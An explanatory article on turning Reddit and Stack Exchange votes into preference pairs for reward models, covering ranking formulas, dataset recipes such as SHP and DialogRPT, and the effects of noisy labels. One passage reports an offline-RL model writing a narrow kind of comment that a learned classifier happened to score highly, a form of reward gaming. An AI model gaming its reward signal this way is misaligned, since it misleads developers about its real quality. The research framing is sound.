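# Forum votes as preference data: where the errors come from and how well they can be filtered

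## How forum voting works and how a reward model learns from it

Forum votes are the upvotes and downvotes that people give posts and replies on websites such as Reddit, a collection of discussion boards, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow. AI developers have used these votes as training data. When two people answer the same question and one answer ends up with more points, a developer can store the answers as a preference pair, which is two replies to the same prompt with a label marking the preferred one. With enough pairs, developers can train a reward model, which gives higher scores to replies that people are expected to like more. They then use the scores to rank replies or to train another model, such as a chatbot.

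Forum votes are attractive mostly because they are cheap. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) pointed out that good human feedback is expensive and that the resulting datasets tend to be small. They therefore trained their models first on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits, then on smaller sets of purpose-made comparisons. With the first stage, large models needed fewer purpose-made comparisons to reach a given accuracy. Forum data is also plentiful. Reddit alone holds more than 27 billion posts and comments, according to Fischer (2026) in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*.

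However, the people who voted were using a website, not labelling data. The site's rules determined who could vote, what voters gave up to cast a vote, and which replies they saw first.

### Who can vote, and what a vote is for

On Reddit, any registered user can vote once, up or down, on each post and each comment. The score is upvotes minus downvotes, and every item starts at 1 because Reddit automatically counts an upvote from the author. Voters lose nothing by voting. Reddit's informal code of conduct, reddiquette, asks people to upvote what contributes to the conversation and downvote what is off topic or adds nothing. It also asks them not to downvote something merely because they disagree with it or dislike it, but the software doesn't enforce any of these guidelines.

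Visitors without an account can read but not vote, and they are the majority. Oberoi (2026) reported in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* that nearly 59% of Reddit's daily visitors were logged out in the third quarter of 2026. The company's chief operating officer told Fischer that logged-in users are about five times as engaged, so they probably account for a larger share of pages read than of visitors. Reddit now plans to become a mainly logged-in site and is starting tests outside the United States, so the share of its readers who can vote may well rise.

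Stack Exchange ties voting rights to reputation, the points a member gains chiefly when others upvote their posts. On Stack Overflow, a member has long needed 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote. In autumn 2025 the site began giving everyone below those thresholds up to five "free votes" a week (Stack Overflow, 2025). A free vote changes the post's score like any other vote but doesn't affect the author's reputation. Newer Stack Overflow scores therefore include votes from complete beginners, while older ones reflect members with at least a little reputation.

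A downvote on an answer also takes one point from the voter's own reputation, which is meant to deter targeted or abusive downvoting, according to Stack Overflow's help page. There is no penalty for upvoting or for downvoting a question. The penalty gives a reader who finds an answer mediocre a small reason to move on without voting, so answer scores on Stack Exchange probably under-record mild disapproval.

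Stack Exchange's help page *What is voting down?* reserves downvotes for problems of quality, effort or accuracy, which for answers means being wrong or too thin to be useful. Upvotes are defined more loosely. The help-centre text reproduced in the discussion thread *What are down votes for* describes an upvote as a signal that a post is "interesting, well-researched, and useful", but an answer can easily have one of these qualities without the others. The official meanings of votes also differ between the two sites, so a factually wrong comment that starts a good discussion deserves an upvote by Reddit's etiquette and a downvote by Stack Exchange's.

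Stack Exchange has a second signal, the accepted answer. The person who asked the question can mark one answer with a green tick, usually because it solved their problem. The tick reflects one person's judgment, and that person did not know the answer when they asked. But they have often tried the solution, which many voters have not.

### How scores decide what readers see

Both sites use votes to order replies, so a score depends partly on earlier scores. Of Reddit's several orders, the two that matter most are "best", its usual order for comments, and "hot", its traditional order for posts. The formulas below come from the source code that Reddit published until 2017, and the company may have adjusted them since.

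"Best" ranks a comment by a cautious estimate of the share of voters who like it. Suppose a comment has $n$ votes, of which a fraction $\hat p$ are upvotes. A comment with 5 upvotes out of 5 has a perfect record, but a short one. Reddit therefore ranks by the lower end of a confidence interval (the Wilson interval) around $\hat p$:

$$L=\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

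Here $z$ sets the degree of caution, and Reddit's code used about 1.28. $L$ falls further below $\hat p$ when there are fewer votes. It is 0.75 for the comment with 5 upvotes and no downvotes, and 0.68 for one with 60 upvotes and 20 downvotes. The first comment therefore appears above the second, even though the first has a score of 5 and the second has a score of 40.

In that example, the second comment has a much higher score, but the first ranks higher by Reddit's own estimate of approval. Both are reasonable readings of the same votes, so anyone who builds preference pairs by comparing scores is choosing one reading over the other.

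"Hot" trades votes against age. With $s$ for the score and $t$ for the time of posting, in seconds after a fixed date in 2005, the formula is

$$\text{hot}=\operatorname{sign}(s)\cdot\log_{10}\max(|s|,1)+\frac{t}{45000}$$

Because of the logarithm, going from 10 points to 100 helps a post as much as going from 1 to 10. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with 100 points ties with a 10-point post that is 12.5 hours newer. This order determines which discussions attract readers, while "best" determines which replies they see. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) noted that Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments by default, though popular posts often drew thousands. Comments are ranked only against other replies to the same parent, so a reply deep in a thread can outscore the comment it answers.

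Stack Exchange has a simpler default, which sorts answers from highest score to lowest. For years the one exception was the accepted answer, which appeared at the top whatever its score. Stack Overflow dropped this exception in September 2021, after users had requested the change almost every year since 2013. The company then asked the other sites what they wanted. Several objected to the change, so the company kept the old rule except where a community voted to remove it. Mathematics, Physics and Ask Ubuntu removed it, while Super User, Code Review and Puzzling kept it. Two answers with the same score may therefore have earned it under different sorting rules, depending on the site and the year. The evidence on position bias addresses how much the top position affects votes.

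### What outsiders can see

A dataset builder works from public records, and these are much thinner than the records the companies hold.

Reddit deliberately blurs its vote counts, which is known as fuzzing, so that spammers cannot easily check whether their votes registered. When Glenski and Weninger collected their data in 2013 and 2014, Reddit was fuzzing the separate totals of upvotes and downvotes on posts but said the difference between them was accurate. In mid-2014 it removed the separate totals and kept a single points figure. Administrators later said that the rankings were accurate but the displayed scores were only approximate. As far as Glenski and Weninger knew, the comment scores in their data were not fuzzed. Where fuzzing does apply, it could swap the order of two replies at 3 and 2 points, but it is very unlikely to matter for replies at 300 and 20.

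The loss of separate upvote and downvote totals does more damage. A Reddit comment comes with its author, posting time, score and a yes-or-no flag for controversy. A score of 5 could mean five upvotes and no downvotes, or 105 upvotes and 100 downvotes. Reddit's "best" formula needs both totals, so an outsider cannot recompute the order in which Reddit displayed the replies.

Stack Exchange publishes considerably more. It releases regular dumps of its public data and runs the Data Explorer, a searchable copy of the same databases. Each vote has its own row. The thread *What is UpVotes of Users in database schema documentation*, on the network's discussion site, reproduces a typical one:

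| Field | Value in the sample row | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Id | 4422 | Number of the vote record |
| PostId | 858 | The question or answer that received the vote |
| VoteTypeId | 2 | 2 for an upvote, 3 for a downvote |
| CreationDate | 2013-11-04, 00:00:00 | The day of the vote, with the clock set to midnight |
| UserId | (absent) | Present only for a few other record types, such as bounties, which are offers of reputation as a prize |

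Stack Overflow withholds voters' identities as a matter of policy. Its *Learn more about your site with the SE Data Explorer* (2016) lists voting behaviour, along with email addresses, as sensitive information that the public copy omits. Each member's public row gives the total number of upvotes and downvotes they have cast, but not which posts they voted on. The dumps also don't record how many people saw a given answer; they give only a view count for the whole question page.

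An outsider can chart a Stack Exchange answer's score day by day, separate upvotes from downvotes, and see that thirty votes arrived on one date. They cannot tell whether those votes came from thirty strangers who followed a link or from one person with thirty accounts. Totals can also hide reciprocal voting. Suppose four members each post an answer and cast one upvote. In one version, Ann and Ben vote for each other, and so do Cal and Dee. In another, Ann votes for Ben, Ben for Cal, Cal for Dee and Dee for Ann. Every answer scores 1 in both versions, but only the first contains reciprocal pairs, which an investigator would look for if they recurred week after week. Telling the versions apart requires knowing who voted for whom, which Stack Exchange withholds.

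The companies do have that column. During the free-votes trial, Stack Overflow promised on its help page that staff would check voting patterns daily and reverse suspicious votes. Outsiders get the totals left after this cleaning and have no good way to judge how thorough it was.

Even this limited access is shrinking. Reddit set 13 November 2026 as the end date for its RSS feeds, will begin cutting off unregistered apps from its data interface on 12 January 2027, and will close the remaining public access that March, according to staff announcements quoted by Heer (2026) in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*. It will still license content to paying partners; it signed deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024. On Stack Exchange, some users complain in posts listed under *Questions tagged data-dump* that the full dump has become painful to download, and one reports fabricated entries in the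 file of posts. Researchers who want to re-examine forum votes will increasingly depend on old archives.

### From pairs to a reward

A reward model learns from pairs through an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number. The chance that a person prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ depends only on the gap $d$ between their rewards, through a formula that Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, sets out:

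$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)=\sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad \text{where } d=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which turns a gap of zero into a probability of one half and a large positive gap into a probability near 1. Suppose the model gives one reply a reward of 2.0 and the other 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people would choose the first reply 82 times in 100. Rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, since only the gap matters.

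Training adjusts the model so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible. For each pair, with $y_w$ the reply that the label marks as preferred, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

and the training procedure lowers the average of this quantity over all pairs. In the example above, if the label agrees with the model, the loss is 0.20. If the label points the other way, the loss is 1.70. The pressure on the model to change the gap is one minus the probability it gave to the label: 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. A label that contradicts the model thus pulls about four and a half times as hard as one that agrees with it. This is desirable when the model is wrong. When the label is wrong, the same arithmetic gives the mistake more influence than a correct label would have had.

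The loss also takes no account of why a label came out as it did. Suppose the model cannot distinguish a hundred pairs from one another, and the longer reply has the higher score in eighty of them. The loss is then lowest when the model's reward for the longer reply exceeds its reward for the shorter one by $\log(80/20)$, or about 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8 that the longer reply is preferred. The fit is the same whether readers valued the extra detail or long replies gathered votes for some other reason.

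In the usual kind of preference data, a person sees two replies side by side and picks one, which is how Askell and colleagues collected their own feedback. A forum voter instead judges one reply, perhaps without having seen the other, and the dataset builder compares the two afterwards by subtracting or dividing their vote totals. In Lambert's terms, a vote is closer to a rating than to a ranking, because it is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single item. The size of the difference between totals is usually discarded as well, because the loss function requires only a preferred reply and a rejected one. Unless the builder adds weights, 12 points against 4 and 1,200 against 4 produce the same label.

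Training on these pairs therefore assumes that a higher score means readers found the reply better. This is a sound inference if the same people read both replies, judged each on its merits, and were not influenced by one another or by the score already displayed. Suppose instead that 500 people read the answer with 12 points and only 20 read the answer with 4. The first answer earned about one net upvote for every 40 readers and the second earned one for every 5, but the preference pair still marks the first as better.

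## How datasets turn votes into preference pairs

Suppose three people answer the same question. Reply A appears first and ends up with a score of 40. Reply B appears 40 minutes later and reaches 12, and reply C appears five hours after A and reaches 15. Comparing raw scores gives three preference pairs: A over B, A over C, and C over B. But A could collect votes for five hours before C was posted, an advantage unrelated to its content.

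Several researchers who built vote datasets knew about this problem and added rules about which pairs to keep. The rules differ so much that one dataset would keep only A over B from this thread, while another would keep only C over B.

### Replies posted close together

One remedy is to compare only replies of about the same age. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* to train DialogRPT, a set of models that predict which of two Reddit replies will get the stronger response. Both replies in a pair had to be posted within an hour of each other and share the same context, meaning the whole chain of messages from the original post to the comment being answered.

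The preferred reply also had to lead by a minimum gap in both points and percentage rank. Rank matters because a small share of threads collects most of the votes, so a ten-point lead can mean much less in a busy thread than in a quiet one. The paper doesn't give the size of either gap. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could only be the rejected one, so two replies scoring −3 and −10 don't form a pair.

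In the example thread, A and B are 40 minutes and 28 points apart, so the dataset probably keeps the pair, with A preferred. C was posted more than four hours after both, so the window excludes it. The window limits head starts but doesn't remove them, and A still has one of 40 minutes over B.

The full training set had 133 million pairs, of which 40.7 million compared vote totals. The others compared how many direct replies a comment drew or how long the conversation after it ran, or they set a human reply against a random or machine-written one. Votes measured something rather different from replies, since the rank correlation between a comment's vote total and its number of direct replies was only 0.35, where 1 means the same order. Gao and colleagues suggested that people who have upvoted a comment may feel no need to answer it.

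### Rounding the scores

Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, ignored posting times. For Stack Exchange they compressed the votes instead. With $u$ for an answer's upvotes, which must be net of downvotes since the rule allows for negative values, the score is

$$s=\operatorname{round}\big(\log_2(1+u)\big)+\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the asker accepted the answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

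and an answer with negative $u$ gets −1. They then sampled two answers with different scores from each question and skipped questions where every answer tied. Without the bonus for acceptance, the formula sorts answers into bands:

| Net upvotes | Rounded score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 5 to 10 | 3 |
| 11 to 21 | 4 |
| 22 to 44 | 5 |
| 45 to 89 | 6 |

If the example thread were on Stack Exchange, B and C would tie at 4 and A would have 5. The sampled pair would be A over B or A over C, and the three-point difference in votes between B and C would have no effect. Rounding removes many narrow margins this way, but not all. Answers with 11 and 21 upvotes tie, while answers with 21 and 22 round to different scores and can form a pair.

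Acceptance raises an answer's score about as much as doubling its votes. If the asker had accepted B, its score would be 5, equal to A's and higher than C's, even though C has more votes than B. The other recipes described here can only discard pairs, not reverse the order of the raw scores.

For Reddit, Askell and colleagues sampled two chains of comments that differed only in the last comment, and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. They used neither rounding nor a minimum gap, so any of the three pairs in the example could come up, including A over C. Instead, they filtered the text, using only a whitelist of about 50 subreddits (Reddit's topic boards) that they believed had the best data, and removing deleted comments and comments by bots. They left out AmItheAsshole, where users judge one another's conduct, because it overlapped with one of their later tests.

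The result was 5.8 million training pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit. Another 1.4 million came from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, so their labels don't depend on votes. About 70% of all the pairs came from Stack Exchange.

### Keeping only late winners

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford released in 2023, uses the later-reply rule. It includes a pair only if the higher-scoring reply was posted after the lower-scoring one. The reasoning is that a later reply has usually had less exposure, so its lead is harder to attribute to visibility.

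In the example, A has the highest score but came first, so the rule drops both of its pairs and A disappears from the data. The only pair left is C over B, since C scored higher despite arriving four hours and twenty minutes later. Under this rule, the first reply in any thread can only be the rejected member of a pair, and the last can only be the preferred one.

The first numbered selection rule on the dataset's data card has the time order backwards, because it requires the preferred comment to be written "no later than" the other. The card's introduction correctly gives the opposite order, as does its definition of the field `seconds_difference`, which is the number of seconds from the rejected comment to the preferred one and is never negative. A programmer who followed the numbered rule would keep A over B and A over C, the pairs the dataset is meant to exclude.

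The remaining rules concern which posts and comments qualify at all:

| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Subreddit | At least 100,000 subscribers; posts that ask questions or give instructions; replies valued for being helpful and resting on something more objective than personal experience |
| Post | A text post rather than a link, made before 2023, never edited, not marked as adult content, with a score of at least 10 |
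| Comment | A direct reply to the post, with a score of at least 2, so at least one upvote besides the automatic one |
| Authors | No deleted users or moderators; no replies by the person who wrote the post |
| Volume | At most 50 comments collected per post |

Fifty comments could give 1,225 pairs, though far fewer meet all the conditions. To find posts, the team took the 1,000 top-scoring posts in each subreddit and used Reddit's search to look for 25 posts similar to each, which yielded up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. The sample therefore starts from questions that were already popular.

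SHP has 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits. About 42% come from engineering, cooking and baking questions, and less than 1% come from AskHistorians, which the dataset card highlights because its moderators expect citations. The card includes a warning that the preferred reply isn't necessarily the more factual one.

Because SHP requires a minimum comment score, it excludes replies that readers clearly disliked, even as the rejected half of a pair. DialogRPT's rules allowed them in that role. A model trained only on SHP learns to tell liked replies from better-liked ones, but gets no examples of replies with negative scores.

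The extended version, *SHP-2*, has 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. It uses the same time rule and repeats the same backwards line. Its thresholds are looser for Stack Exchange, where a question needs a score of only 5 and an answer can have any score except zero. It allows negative scores there because its makers judged that on a strictly moderated site they mostly mark wrong answers rather than abusive ones, and wrong answers are useful to learn from.

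### Large sets without a time rule

The largest public dataset of this kind does not account for posting time. The H4 team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, built it from Stack Exchange posts and included a preference score for each answer. The catalogue *awesome llm human preference datasets* lists 10 million questions in it, each with at least two answers.

A processed version, *StackExchange Paired*, turns these questions into pairs of a better-rated and a worse-rated answer. It samples at most 10 pairs per question, a limit that only affects questions with six or more answers. Even so, the set has between 10 million and 100 million entries, at least 25 times as many as SHP.

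*Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a Hugging Face guide to training chatbots, uses Stack Exchange scores to infer which of two answers users preferred. It trains a reward model on 100,000 of these pairs in a single pass, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and tests it on another 50,000. The guide then uses the reward model to train a question-answering model, so any advantage that early answers had in the vote totals can pass into that model's training.

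### A reward without a comparison

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, turned votes into rewards instead of preference pairs. They introduced ILQL, a form of reinforcement learning that works from a fixed body of existing text, and tested it on 4 million Reddit comments. A comment with a positive vote total earned a reward of 10, and one with a negative total earned 0. They used only two reward levels because subreddits differ enormously in size, so raw totals would partly reflect the size of the audience.

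Replies A, B and C would all get 10. Ignoring the difference between 12 points and 40 removes most of what A gained by being early, but it also means the method cannot learn which of two liked replies is better.

Reddit users had not voted on the comments that the trained model wrote, so Snell and colleagues trained a separate classifier on held-out comments to predict whether a comment would end up positive. Based on its predictions, ILQL's comments scored 9.83 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.87 for ordinary fine-tuning (further training on example text) and 7.06 for fine-tuning on positively rated comments alone.

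These figures measure how well comments scored with the classifier, and real voters might judge them differently. In another test, a toxicity filter gave harmless comments 0, moderately toxic ones −5 and toxic ones −10. The model trained on real upvotes averaged −5.00 with no measurable spread, so practically every comment it wrote was rated moderately toxic, while ordinary fine-tuning averaged −3.51. Such uniformity suggests that the model had learned to write a narrow kind of comment that the classifier happened to score highly.

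### What models learn from the pairs

Researchers usually test a vote-trained model by holding out some of the pairs and checking how often it picks the higher-scoring reply. Random guessing gets 50%. DialogRPT, trained on data from 2011 and 2012, got 68.3% on vote pairs from 2013. Picking by reply length alone got 53.1%, and a method that averaged the past success of each word got 57.1%. In the word analysis, words such as "lol", "wow" and "awesome" were associated with fewer votes.

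On SHP, the language model FLAN-T5-xl reached 72 to 73% accuracy across all subreddits and between 65 and 80% on individual ones. The SHP team also released two reward models named SteamSHP, trained on SHP and Anthropic's purpose-made helpfulness comparisons. The 780-million-parameter model reached 72.0% and the 3-billion-parameter model 72.8%. Nearly quadrupling the size added less than one point, which suggests that something other than model size limited accuracy. Wrong labels and real disagreement among readers could both have contributed.

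SHP's higher accuracy is weak evidence that its rule is better than DialogRPT's, because the two tests differ in year, subreddits, model and minimum score. A more serious problem is that the held-out pairs are built the same way as the training pairs, so they contain the same systematic errors. If early replies win too often in both, a model can score higher by learning to recognise typical early replies. When the model and the label disagree, the accuracy figure doesn't show which was wrong.

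In a study by Gao and colleagues, five crowdworkers who weren't voting on a forum looked at each of 1,000 pairs of replies and chose the one they would rather send or receive. Combined predictions of votes, direct replies and conversation length matched the crowdworkers' preferences 62.9% of the time. Multiplying these predictions by the score from a classifier that recognised human-sounding text raised the agreement to 79.2%. With the same classifier, predictions of votes alone agreed with the crowdworkers 76.0% of the time.

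Votes carried the most weight in the best-fitting combination, so they seem to be closer to what people prefer than the number of replies is. But the replies in this check were all machine-written, which is why sounding human mattered so much. The crowdworkers did not re-judge the Reddit pairs that the models had trained on, so this experiment does not show how often those vote labels agree with independent readers.

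Askell and colleagues also tested whether their first training stage, which they call preference model pretraining, would help with other tasks that had little data of their own. The tasks were choosing the better summary, choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, and five tests of moral judgment. With 500 pairs of task data, the stage clearly raised accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less.

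Askell and colleagues got better results when they split each pair in two instead of training on "A is better than B". In one half, A tagged "good" beats A tagged "bad". In the other, B tagged "bad" beats B tagged "good". The model then learns whether a reply is good or bad without comparing A with B. On average, these binary labels did about 5 percentage points better than ranked ones with 500 pairs of task data, and about 2 points better with 5,000.

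Their explanation is that a model trained on rankings learns a detailed order of replies, much of which it must unlearn when the next task has a different order. They tested this with made-up symbols in an arbitrary ranking. The more they scrambled the order between the two stages, the less the first stage helped, and binary labels did better than heavily scrambled rankings but worse than lightly scrambled ones. So the fine detail in forum scores was somewhat harmful for other tasks. The detail could still be accurate, since even perfectly accurate votes on cooking advice would rank things differently from a test of moral judgment.

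Another problem with binary labels is that they mark a reply as good or bad only relative to the other reply in its pair. In the example thread, C would be labeled "bad" if the sampler paired it with A and "good" if the sampler paired it with B.

The other finding is more awkward for anyone who wants to train on votes alone. When Askell and colleagues used only the preference loss, the first stage helped at very small amounts of task data and then fell behind having no such stage at all. It worked reliably only when they added a second loss that taught the model to reproduce the text of the preferred reply:

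$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitate preferred}}$$

Imitation alone gave about the same result as skipping the stage, so the vote labels did contribute something. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained with only the preference loss can rely on trivial features, such as length or word frequency, that predict votes but don't carry over to other tasks.

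They also tried replacing the lower-voted Reddit comment in each pair with text written by a model of about 3 billion parameters. This helped significantly more on the sensible-continuation task and somewhat more on summaries, while results on the moral tests were mixed. Both tasks that improved contain machine-written text, which may explain the gain. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can benefit from this stage without any pair in which voters preferred one human comment to another.

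### What people still use, and what they can still get

SHP is old for this field, but researchers still trained on it throughout 2026. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used it for training and then used the smaller SteamSHP model to judge the results. That judge picks the higher-voted comment 72% of the time and was trained largely on the same kind of votes. A method can therefore score well by reproducing what the judge learned, including its mistakes.

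*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) used 120 SHP pairs for each of five separately trained models and truncated the text to 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Many SHP comments are much longer, so the truncated text may have contained little of the detail that readers voted for.

Both papers state the later-reply rule correctly, but *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) and *Pref-CTRL* (2026) leave it out and describe SHP as preferring the comment with the higher score. The omission doesn't change the downloaded labels, but it leaves readers without the most important fact about them. Someone who rebuilt the dataset from those descriptions would get all three pairs from the example thread instead of one.

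*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) used SHP's pairs from the subreddit ExplainLikeImFive and the H4 Stack Exchange set, excluding posts that were mostly code. Newer reward models also learn from votes, combined with other data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) included 12,000 pairs from LitBench, a creative-writing dataset whose labels come from upvotes. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used LitBench for part of a 60,000-pair mixture.

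Only some of the older datasets are public. Gao and colleagues published DialogRPT's data and models, and researchers can download SHP and its successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, from Hugging Face. Anthropic never released its Reddit pairs.

Making a new Reddit dataset has become legally riskier and technically harder. The Stanford team scraped SHP under Reddit's developer terms, without a written agreement. By July 2023, when the team last updated SHP-2's licence notice, those terms no longer gave permission to train models on users' posts without the rightsholders' agreement, and the team cited an earlier version.

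In October 2025 Reddit sued several data-scraping companies and the AI search firm Perplexity. Reddit alleges that the companies took its posts from Google's search results, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026). Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) criticised the suit as a threat to open access. In the summer of 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan let most of the case proceed, without deciding who is right, as Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reported.

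In a separate case, another judge found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). If other courts agree, a researcher who scrapes comments and scores could face a contract claim even where copyright law allows the copying.

Stack Overflow now sells commercial access to more than 58 million questions and answers, along with feedback signals from users and moderators, and requires its partners to credit the source. The public dumps are still the best source for people without such a deal. They contain scores, accepted answers and posting times, so a dataset builder can apply Anthropic's rounding, DialogRPT's one-hour window or SHP's later-reply rule to the same questions and count the pairs each one keeps.

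## Random error, systematic error and real disagreement

A vote label that looks wrong may be a chance mistake, part of a consistent bias, or a fair record of disagreement among readers. More data corrects some of these problems but entrenches others.

Random error means label mistakes that are equally likely to favour either reply and are independent between votes or pairs. Systematic error means label mistakes that favour one kind of reply, such as early, long or popular ones. Real disagreement means that voters judged the replies and came to different views, so it isn't a mistake.

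### Three votes that are hard to classify

A reader who means to upvote a reply may hit the downvote arrow by mistake. If such slips happen equally often in both directions, regardless of the reply, they are random error. But suppose an app puts the downvote arrow where people rest their thumbs while scrolling. The slips are then systematic error, because most of them are downvotes and long replies, which take more scrolling, collect more of them.

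Systematic error can arise when a member answers a question and then downvotes every rival answer. The votes are deliberate, but they don't reflect the member's opinion of the rivals. Across a whole site they might look random, since it is partly luck which answers come from people with this habit. But within a thread, all the downvotes help the same answer, so the errors aren't independent. If people with the habit also tend to answer quickly or write in a recognisable style, a reward model can learn to favour that style.

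Finally, suppose the members of a subreddit read a careful explanation and a good joke, and upvote the joke. The resulting label accurately records their taste, and misleads only a developer who wanted to know which reply was more useful.

When votes conflict, the disagreement is real if each vote expresses what the voter thought of the reply. A vote that doesn't is an error, which is systematic if such votes are concentrated on one kind of reply and random if they aren't. Asking voters might not reveal whether their votes express what they thought. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 paid raters choose between pairs of AI replies, then sometimes showed them the rejected reply as the one they had picked. In 91% of 200 such trials, the rater didn't notice the swap, and many went on to explain why the reply they had rejected was better.

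The labels alone can't reliably distinguish error from real disagreement. In the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 0.8 means that one reader in five prefers the other reply, so a label from that reader contradicts the majority without being wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated how well such a label can be told from a flipped one. Even an observer who knew the true reward gap $d$, and thought a flip as likely as not beforehand, would misjudge a single label with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. That is 20% when readers split 80 to 20, and 45% when they split 55 to 45.

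There is reason to distrust automatic counts of "noisy" labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) applied Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, to several datasets. Cleanlab flagged 47.77% of the Stanford Reddit pairs, 38.97% of Anthropic's purpose-made comparisons and only 3.58% of HelpSteer, another purpose-made set. If 47.77% of the Reddit labels were random flips, even a perfect model could match only about 52% of held-out labels, yet models trained on these pairs match about 72%. Many of the flagged Reddit labels must therefore be something other than random flips, such as real disagreement, systematic error that models can learn to predict, or false alarms.

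### What random flips do to a pair

Let $p$ be the share of readers who prefer reply A to reply B, and suppose every label has the same chance $e$ of pointing the wrong way. A label can favour A because the reader preferred A and the label is right, or because the reader preferred B and the label is wrong. Adding the two gives the observed preference:

$$p'=(1-e)p+e(1-p)=(1-2e)p+e$$

With $p=0.8$ and $e=0.2$, the observed preference is 0.68. A reward model that fits the labels exactly sets the gap between the replies at $\log\big(p'/(1-p')\big)$, so the gap falls from about 1.39 to 0.75. A still has the higher reward. Subtracting one half from both sides shows why:

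$$p'-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

The factor $1-2e$ is positive when $e$ is below one half, so the observed preference stays on the same side of one half as the true one. When $e$ equals one half, the labels carry no information, and when $e$ is above one half, the observed preference is on the opposite side from the true one.

Random flips don't shrink all gaps equally. With 20% flips:

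| True preference for A | True reward gap | Observed preference | Observed reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 |

At this flip rate, no observed preference can exceed 0.8, so a near-unanimous pair looks merely lopsided. Collecting more labels doesn't fix this, because the average for a true preference of 0.8 still settles at 0.68. More labels do increase confidence about which reply is preferred. For closely matched replies, the number needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many labels at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%, compared with no flips. Developers who know the flip rate can also correct the loss for it.

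A reward model fits all its pairs with one set of weights, so a result about a single pair may not hold for the whole model. Luo and colleagues studied a simple case where the reward is a weighted sum of a reply's features. If the features are symmetrically distributed, random flips that are independent of them shrink all the weights by the same factor. The model then ranks replies in the same order, but with less confidence.

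Forum data breaks one assumption of this derivation, even when voting mistakes are perfectly random. The labels come from vote totals, so one wrong vote matters much more when the scores are close. Downvoting by mistake instead of upvoting changes a score by two points. That can reverse a pair with scores of 3 and 2, but a pair with scores of 12 and 4 keeps its order even after three such mistakes. Wrong labels are therefore concentrated among near-ties, where the flip rate can be far above the average.

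Wu found that the damage from wrong labels can depend heavily on which pairs they fall on. When he swapped 30% of the labels in a training set, choosing the pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while choosing those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. He swapped every label in the chosen group, which is more extreme than the errors careless voting would produce. Still, the result suggests that the overall share of wrong labels is a poor guide to the damage they cause.

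### Random errors in trained models

Wu also swapped labels uniformly at random in Anthropic's comparisons, at rates from 0 to 50%. The average reward gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and about 33% for one with 2 billion. The formula above predicts halving at 25% when the two replies are evenly matched and earlier when one is clearly better. The larger model tolerated more swaps than this, so the formula describes the general pattern but doesn't predict exact results for a particular model.

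Accuracy hardly moved at low swap rates, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped. This is as the derivation would suggest, since accuracy depends only on which reply gets the higher reward, and random flips mostly do not change that. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reported a similar pattern for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy was 63.3% with the original labels, 62.9% with 20% random flips and 57.0% with 40%.

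A reward model can keep its accuracy and still become worse at choosing replies. Wu had each model choose the best of up to 64 replies, then scored the choice with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit over choosing at random shrank as the swap rate rose, and disappeared at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

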